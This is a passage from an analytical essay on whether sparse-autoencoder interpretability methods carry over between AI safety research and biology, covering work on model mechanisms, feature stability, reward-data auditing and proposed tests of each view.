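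A better study would list everyone who wrote about sparse autoencoders in language models in 2023 and 2024 and record what they were working on two years later. It would need a comparison group, such as interpretability researchers who used other methods, because researchers often change subjects. It should also survey those who left about what they would otherwise have done, since safety research loses more when someone who would have audited language models leaves than when someone who would have taken a job in advertising does.

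Safety researchers' use of sparse features is changing too. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that these features are valuable because people can inspect them, not because they solve superposition. It describes a system where one network compresses a model's activations into a sparse set of concepts, and another answers questions about the model using only those concepts. The system is trained to predict what the model will do, rather than to reconstruct its activations as a sparse autoencoder is. Biologists who start with a standard sparse autoencoder library may therefore be learning a version of the method that some safety researchers are already replacing.

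### Interpreting the model or the world

*From Observation to Insight* (Posner, Lei and Schölkopf, 2026) raises an objection that applies whichever view is right: interpretability explains the model, not the world. Training rewards a model for accurate predictions, and a model can often predict well without learning the mechanism that produces the data. An autoencoder can't find a mechanism that the model hasn't learned.

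A planet on a circular orbit shows how this can happen. Suppose someone records its horizontal position x at regular intervals, and it moves through an angle θ between observations. Its next position is exactly:

next x = 2·cos θ · (current x) − (previous x)

If θ is 30 degrees and the last two positions were 1 and 0.866, the formula correctly gives 0.5. A model could calculate θ from earlier observations and predict the orbit indefinitely. But the formula doesn't include gravity or mass, so it can't be used to predict how the orbit would change if the star were heavier. Someone who interpreted this model perfectly would find a useful pattern but not Newton's law.

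Posner and colleagues cite a study in which models learned to predict the paths of planets accurately but consistently failed to learn Newtonian mechanics. They also point to single-cell models, which do not yet beat simpler methods at predicting the effects of experimentally altering a gene. They find protein models more encouraging, since autoencoders have recovered established concepts such as binding sites from them.

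Posner and colleagues conclude that people cannot simply extract an explanation after training and should instead design models to learn reusable mechanisms from the start. Their evidence shows only that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that a model has learned the mechanism, and other models may have learned one. The researchers also have their own design to promote, and they leave open whether larger models trained only to predict might still learn mechanisms.

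Safety researchers want to understand the model itself, including any errors in how it represents the world. A biologist mainly wants to learn about cells and only incidentally about Geneformer, so the objection weakens the case for generalization more than it weakens the case for safety research.

Scientists can check their interpretation of a feature against outside data. The Boltz-1 study does this systematically. A language model proposes a biological label for a feature, and the researchers turn the label into a falsifiable prediction, written as a short program, which they check against expert annotations. *Genome-Factory* (2025), a software library for DNA models, instead fits statistical models that relate features to outside information, such as laboratory measurements or whether a sequence contains a known motif. It describes this as a first step, not a fully validated tool for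 discovery.

Outside tests can also produce disappointing results, as they did when Kendiukhov compared Geneformer's features with real gene experiments. That finding supports Posner and colleagues' view of single-cell models and shows that researchers can detect when a model has not learned a mechanism.

This reply is limited, however, because existing annotations can confirm only what biologists already know. If a feature represents something new, researchers have to make a new measurement to confirm it, as Goodfire began to do with DNA fragment length.

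Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, gives a more ambitious reply in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He argues that a model trained to predict genomes should learn evolution, the process that produced them, and he points out that Goodfire recovered the tree of life from Evo 2. The tree is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because closely related species have similar DNA. A model could arrange species in a tree by similarity alone, without representing mutation or natural selection.

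### What has come back to safety research

If the spread is healthy, improvements made in other fields should eventually help safety researchers. A few ideas from those fields have reached safety research, with mixed results.

The best-documented case is a failure. Fel and colleagues' Archetypal SAE, developed on image models, seemed to make different training runs agree. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) tested it on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and found that the runs agreed only because they had started from the same dictionary. The design takes its starting directions from clusters in the data, and every run used the same clusters, so the distance between the dictionaries was zero before training began and remained zero during training.

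Brzozowski and Chung then gave each run a different random start and measured the distance (1 minus the cosine) from each feature to its nearest match in the other run. After 50 million tokens, the average distance was about 0.35 for the archetypal design and 0.17 for an ordinary TopK autoencoder, so the intended fix slowed convergence in this test.

They also found a flaw in how researchers measure agreement. Activations often share a large average component m, so two directions can look alike whatever they represent. If each direction is m plus a separate part u, and these parts are at right angles to m and to one another, the cosine between any two directions is:

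cosine = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + ‖u‖²)

The average cosine between cluster centres was 0.36 in the language model and 0.30 in DINOv2, an image model. Both fell to almost zero when the researchers subtracted the average. According to Brzozowski and Chung, neither the public demonstration of the archetypal method nor the Overcomplete library makes this correction. They have a rival method for making features stable, but others can easily check the shared starting point. People who chose the archetypal design for its stability have good reason to repeat the test with different starting directions, including on image models.

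Language researchers are also working on the problem. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looks for signs in a single training run that a feature will reappear in others. Across three runs on Pythia-70M at each of three sparsity levels, the best single predictor was how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is. If this also works on larger models and other kinds of data, language research could again help biology, by letting biologists screen features before doing more training runs.

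Biology's ground truth seems to have had less influence on safety research than Goodfire hoped. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls the lack of a reliable ground truth a persistent bottleneck, but its solution is a set of 35 language models with known units at every layer, released for testing interpretability methods. One reason for building them is that nobody knows whether findings from toy models carry over to models of natural language. The same doubt could apply to findings from DNA. There seems to be no documented case of researchers choosing an autoencoder design because it worked on proteins or genomes and then using it to audit a language model.

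Safety researchers have used the work on concept removal in image generators more as an argument for sparse autoencoders than as a tool. Like Google DeepMind, Peng and colleagues cite this work in the method's favour. But Peng and colleagues count an attempt to remove biosecurity-related knowledge from language models among the negative results, and Google DeepMind also reports poor results on this kind of task.

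The most useful contribution back to AI safety may have come from social science. The approach that identified what makes people click on headlines also works on the human ratings that companies use to train chatbots. According to Peng and colleagues, Movva and others used it to identify which features of an answer predict that raters will prefer it, and found that raters often preferred toxic answers. Developers who know this can correct the data before training a model on it. This is a discovery task with a clear safety benefit, and people can check the finding by reading the answers.

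### How to tell the two apart

Several observations would make one view more likely than the other.

| What to examine | Would favour generalization | Would favour drift |
|---|---|---|
| Discoveries | Outside laboratories confirm findings that simpler methods missed | After several years, features still mostly rediscover known facts |
| Careers | Early developers leave safety no faster than similar researchers | They leave faster, and nobody replaces them |
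| Funding | Science budgets pay for the science | Safety funders pay for it without a stated safety benefit |
| Returns | A method improved elsewhere makes a safety audit work better | Improvements stay in the field that made them |
| Standards | New users compare features with probes and random controls | New users repeat mistakes that language researchers have already documented |

The first and last rows concern the method, and the careers and funding rows concern the people and money behind it. Several confirmed discoveries in biology would show that autoencoders are useful there, even if safety research were losing people it needs.

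Rediscovery is still hard to interpret because some studies, such as the one on butterflies, deliberately looked for known traits. To make the discovery test fair, researchers could publish a list of autoencoder features they believe are new, along with the best candidates from PCA and a supervised method, before anyone runs the experiments. A laboratory could then test every candidate without knowing which method suggested it. If the autoencoder's candidates held up more often, biologists would have a good reason to keep using it, whatever safety researchers decide.

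Any benefit to safety research from work in other fields should be tested just as practically. An auditor could look for a hidden fault in a model using a standard autoencoder and one that includes an improvement from another field, with the same time and computing power for each. To show a gain for safety research, the improved version would have to help the auditor find the fault more often. A better reconstruction score or more appealing feature names would not be enough.
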